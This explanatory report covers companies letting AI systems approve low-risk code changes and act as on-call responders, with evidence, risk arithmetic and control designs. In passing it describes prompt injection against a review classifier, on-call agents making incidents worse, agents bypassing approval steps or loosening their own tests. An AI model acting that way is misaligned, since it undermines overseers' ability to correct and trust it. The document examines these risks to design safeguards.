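Meta first used its Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts whether a code change will cause an incident, to relax code freezes. During a freeze, some teams stop all releases for a sensitive period such as the holiday shopping season. Meta (2025) reports that during one such period in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

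The company now uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. Many of the changes it handles come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A change from a runbook goes through five stages:

1. RADAR checks the runbook's last 60 days. It must have caused no incidents, and people must rarely have reverted (undone) or rejected its changes.
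2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that falls under financial reporting law.
3. The risk score must place the change in the safest half of all changes, or the safest fifth if Meta has not put the runbook on its approved list.
4. A language model reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and be at least eight out of ten confident.
5. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then goes live.

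Each runbook also has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000 changes, and Meta can pause any source that causes problems. The default threshold for changes written by people is the safest 5 per cent.

Several smaller companies have similar systems. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports its results in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, and Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports its own in *AI is approving our pull requests*. QCon London's *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026) summarises a talk about the language app Duolingo.

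| Company | Changes approved without waiting for a person | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 331,720 | Reverts at one third of the rate for other changes, and incidents at one fiftieth |
| Vercel | 58 per cent in its largest code repository | None of 671 reverted in the trial |
| Intercom | Over 19 per cent | None reverted in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Duolingo | 10 per cent | Not stated |

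These failure rates are low mainly because the companies picked safe changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Meta study, found that the half of changes a simple model ranked as riskier caused 84.6 per cent of severe incidents. The safer half therefore caused severe incidents at less than a fifth of the riskier half's rate before anyone automated its review. RADAR adds further filters, so a rate of one fiftieth doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal.

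Vercel's trial has a better comparison group, made up of 513 other low-risk changes that still got a human review. The company reverted two of them. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have asked for help with the harder ones. The difference between no reverts in 671 unreviewed changes and two in 513 reviewed ones could easily be chance. The trial is decent evidence that skipping these reviews did little harm, particularly since more than half of Vercel's earlier reviews had produced no comments.

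Intercom reports that its AI-written server code was reverted 0.53 per cent of the time, compared with 5.39 per cent for code written by people. This compares authors rather than reviewers, and over 93 per cent of Intercom's changes now involve an agent, so the few that people write alone may be unusually difficult. Intercom also notes that people had approved every product change that caused its past outages, but this was inevitable if people approved all changes in those years. A case at Vercel is stronger evidence. Its AI classifier marked a change to the site's redirects as high-risk, but a person approved it, and it caused the only incident that led to a rollback during the trial.

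### How well can software pick the safe changes?

All these systems depend on a classifier that separates safe changes from dangerous ones. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested one on past changes at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5 per cent of changes cause an incident. It caught 78.8 per cent of the bad changes, and 92.6 per cent of its warnings were correct. At these rates, it would flag about 43 of every 1,000 changes and miss about 11 of the 50 bad ones. If Prime Video released the rest automatically, about 1.1 per cent of them would cause an incident. That is much lower than 5 per cent but still high for a service that broadcasts live football, and Kurup and colleagues leave the final decision to engineers.

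When asked directly which changes were risky, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about as many of the bad ones but would have flagged nearly 250 changes instead of 43. Language models were more useful for measuring features of the code, which a simpler statistical model then used to predict risk. Newer language models may do better.

The size of a change was a poor guide to its risk. A version of the classifier that used only size, such as the number of lines and files changed, caught 61 per cent of bad changes and gave many more false warnings. One that used only the structure of the code caught 78 per cent. Intercom's agent refuses large changes, which makes the remaining ones easier to check and undo, but a small change can still cause an outage, as the web shop's did when a single number in a settings file was wrong. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* lets configuration changes skip a second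 person if an AI has reviewed them and they don't affect production. Excluding production changes is essential because Meta names configuration changes as another large source of incidents.

Vercel's classifier marks 92 per cent of security changes as high-risk. The other 8 per cent could skip review unless a separate rule requires it. Vercel requires review for changes to sensitive files and for any change to 100 files or more, whatever the classifier's output. These rules also help against an attacker who hides instructions to the classifier in the code it reads.

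### Should agents be on call?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), the engineer Boris Tane goes further than automatic code review, arguing that companies should make AI agents the first responders to every alarm and give them a tool to call a person when they can't solve the problem. Alarm thresholds are set high to avoid waking engineers for minor problems. An agent could investigate far weaker signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for a Tuesday, and find faults before customers do. Tane is building Polylane, a product that does this.

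The proposal leaves more to people than its title suggests. Some repairs would run automatically, but for others the agent would write a fix, attach its evidence and ask an engineer to approve or reject it. Tane also suggests a cautious trial in which a team gives an agent read-only access, assigns it the team's noisiest alarm, and counts over two weeks how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a good way to start, but the team should also test the agent on records of real incidents, because a noisy alarm is nearly always false and an agent that answered "false alarm" every time would score well.

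Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who writes about neglected near misses, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects on-call agents to fix many problems, but worries about the rare incident that is too hard for them. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person, but Hochstein fears that it will try to repair the system and make things worse. Engineers who join later would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents did to the system, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents pursuing a goal in ways no colleague would.

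This is a forecast, but simpler automation has already behaved this way. During the AWS disruption of October 2025, a safeguard kept removing healthy capacity until engineers switched it off. An agent can try many more kinds of repair than that safeguard could, so it can leave the system in a more confusing state.

Others would keep people in charge of every change to a live system. LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, uses agents in customer support and incident response but gives the model no tool that can write to production. The agent proposes a change and a person applies it. A model with a direct tool for changing customer records could bypass any approval step described in its prompt. Keeping people in charge of every change is the safest arrangement, but every repair must then wait for a person, even a 3 a.m. rollback that almost anyone would approve.

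A compromise would answer much of Hochstein's objection. The agent could make two attempts, using only repairs from a short approved list, after which it would automatically lose write access and an engineer would get a call. The engineer would also need a single switch that stops all the agents and a list of everything they had changed.

### A rule for deciding

The choice depends on what a delay costs and how much damage a person would prevent. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration rather than an industry standard, is to automate approval if:

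D + R > (a − h) × L

D is the cost of waiting for a person and R is the cost of that person's time. The chance that the change is bad and still gets through is a with an automatic check and h with a human approver. L is the loss if it does. Two invented cases from the web shop, which leave out R, show how the rule works:

| | Undo a faulty release | Let an agent edit customer accounts |
|---|---|---|
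| Cost of waiting (D) | $5,000 | $2,400 |
| Bad change gets through automatically (a) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bad change gets past a person (h) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss from a bad change (L) | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected loss a person prevents, (a − h) × L | $500 | $50,000 |
| Decision | Automate | Ask a person |

The person is equally good at spotting mistakes in both cases, but the loss is a hundred times larger for the permission change. Human approval of that change is therefore worth the delay even if it reduces the chance of a bad change by only 0.00048, or about one in 2,000.

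A company can sometimes move a change from one column to the other by limiting the loss. Suppose a code change could cost the shop $200,000 if it failed on all 20 servers, and waiting for approval costs $500. With the same chances as before, human review prevents an expected loss of $2,000, so the shop should wait. If the shop releases the change to one server first and an alarm reliably stops the release there, the loss falls to about $10,000. The expected benefit of review then falls to $100, less than the cost of waiting, so automatic approval is the better choice. Starting with one server wouldn't have helped with Microsoft's July update, which ran on every server for months before it failed.

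The rule depends on accurate estimates, and a and h are hard to measure. After n changes with no failures, a company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For Vercel's 671 changes, that limit is roughly 0.45 per cent, which is low enough to approve a change to a button's colour automatically. For the permission change, a failure rate of 0.45 per cent would mean an expected loss of over $22,000, far more than the cost of waiting. The shop would need about 6,250 permission changes in a row without a failure before the record alone justified automatic approval, and it will probably never make that many.

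### A checker with the same blind spots

Automatic approval needs a check that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the change. A checker that shares the agent's misunderstandings can miss the agent's mistakes, as can an approver who relies on the agent's explanation. If 10 per cent of changes are bad and the checker misses 70 per cent of those instead of 20, the bad changes that get through rise from 2 to 7 per cent of all changes. A company that tested its checker on bugs unrelated to those misunderstandings might still believe that the checker misses only 20 per cent.

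On 19 July 2024, an update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's sensor, the software on each computer, receives frequent files of instructions for spotting new kinds of attack. A definitions file stated that one type of instruction would have 21 pieces of data to examine, but the sensor supplied only 20.

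Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new instructions against the same definitions file, so it also expected 21 inputs and passed instructions that the sensor couldn't carry out. The mistake had gone unnoticed since February because every earlier instruction, including those in the tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. One of the July instructions required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

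More checks of the same kind would have made no difference, but running the new instructions on a real sensor would have exposed the fault, because the sensor's behaviour didn't depend on what the definitions file specified. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of instructions this way, and the sensor now checks how many inputs it has before reading one. The company also releases these files in stages now. The fault appeared almost as soon as a computer received the update, so a first group of test machines would very probably have revealed it.

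An agent's write-up can also mislead an AI reviewer, but a test on a copy of the real system doesn't depend on the write-up. Taking some decisions away from a change's author helps too. Stark explains that at Ona, which sells software for coding agents, engineers can't classify their own changes as low-risk. Ona began to consider automatic approval after people accepted 88 per cent of its AI reviewer's comments. The comments are therefore usually worth making, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Ona could measure that by planting known faults, as the shop could for its human approvers. Ideally, these would be faults that Ona's own coding agents had made.

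### Changes to an agent's own controls

A change that weakens a check affects everything that passes through it later, while most other bad changes do their damage once. Suppose a software team makes 300 changes a month, 15 of them faulty, and its tests miss 20 per cent of the faulty ones, so three get through. If an agent loosens the tests so that they miss 70 per cent, 10 or 11 get through every month until somebody notices. That may take a while, because fewer changes fail the weaker tests, which makes the agent's record look better.

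The shop could therefore treat the two directions differently:

| Control | Could go through automatically | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Giving up access the agent doesn't use | Gaining new access |
| Tests | Adding a test that fails on the old fault | Deleting or loosening a test |
| Monitoring | Adding an alarm | Silencing an alarm or keeping fewer records |
| Training | Saving a failed run as a possible example | Training a model on it, or changing what training rewards |
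| Approval rules | Sending more changes to people | Letting more changes skip them |

Even the changes in the middle column need some care. If an agent gives up access, the shop might be unable to issue refunds, and engineers would learn to ignore a hundred new alarms. But these mistakes usually become obvious, and someone can reverse them.

Meta bars runbooks with "test" in their names from automatic release, to keep people involved in changes to its testing systems. Names are a crude way to identify such changes, since a runbook called "speed up the build" might also remove tests. A rule based on which files a change touches would be stronger. The last row of the table also matters at Meta, where one part of the company has relaxed the risk threshold so far that it no longer screens out automated changes, though the language model still has to approve them.

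Agents already change their own guidance. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's build and release systems. After each incident, it adds the cause, the fix and any pitfalls to a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of every investigation. No one has to approve the new entries. This seems acceptable for an agent that only investigates, because an engineer can still reject its conclusion. If the agent could also carry out repairs, a false lesson might lead straight to a harmful change, so someone should check new lessons before the agent acts on them.

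As with the shop's tests, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the list of changes that need approval.

### Stopping automatically, restarting with approval

An unnecessary stop usually wastes some time, but an unnecessary restart can repeat the original harm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about an agent, and only one in 20 of these alarms is genuine. Pausing the agent costs $2,000, and a real incident would cost $1 million. The expected loss from letting the agent continue is $50,000, so the software should pause it without waiting for human approval.

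After a genuine alarm, a person should approve the restart, because the cause may remain even when the symptoms have stopped, as OpenAI found in July. Before approving it, that person should check what caused the alarm and whether the repair addresses that cause.

It helps to set the stopping conditions before anyone has a stake in continuing. Vercel decided it would end its trial if the share of reverted changes tripled to 5.1 per cent, if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if its engineers turned against the system.

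Whether a change goes ahead when nobody responds should also depend on its risk. At Meta, a low-risk automated change goes live after the delay unless someone objects. In Glean's *Oncall copilot*, a guide to building an assistant for on-call engineers, an unanswered request instead goes to someone more senior. Meta's rule suits the removal of unused code, but a system that has just caused harm should restart only if someone approves it.

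Automatic stopping can be dangerous when people depend on the service. The AWS safeguard was a kind of automatic stop, and it made the outage worse. The shop could let software pause any agent and take up to two of the 20 checkout servers out of use. An engineer would have to decide whether to remove more.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

A person can approve a set of changes in advance instead of reviewing each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can do this for AI-based devices. Without advance approval, a manufacturer would generally need new clearance for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

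If FDA approves a predetermined change control plan along with a device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results the device must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

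An approved plan is binding, even though the guidance isn't. The plan lets the manufacturer make changes only within limits that FDA has examined. If an update misses its performance target and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it.

Meta does something similar with fully specified code transformations, such as replacing one function name with another everywhere. People vet the transformation once, and the changes it produces then skip individual AI review. When a language model writes each change, the results can vary, so Meta checks each one.

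The web shop could write a plan for its connection limit:

| Part of the plan | What the shop's engineers approve |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | An agent may set the limit anywhere from 50 to 150 connections per server |
| Tests and release | The checkout test must pass with 30 and 90 customers per server; the change then runs on one server for an hour |
| Risks and safeguards | The old limit returns automatically if checkouts fail; any other change needs a person |

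Such a plan can still allow changes that are safe individually but dangerous together. Suppose the database can handle 2,500 connections at once, and 20 servers can each open up to 100, for a total of 2,000. If the agent raises every server's limit to 150, the total could reach 3,000. Each change would be within the plan and would pass its test on one server, but a busy day could bring down the whole shop. The plan therefore needs a limit on total connections. It also needs an expiry date, because the database and the number of servers will change.
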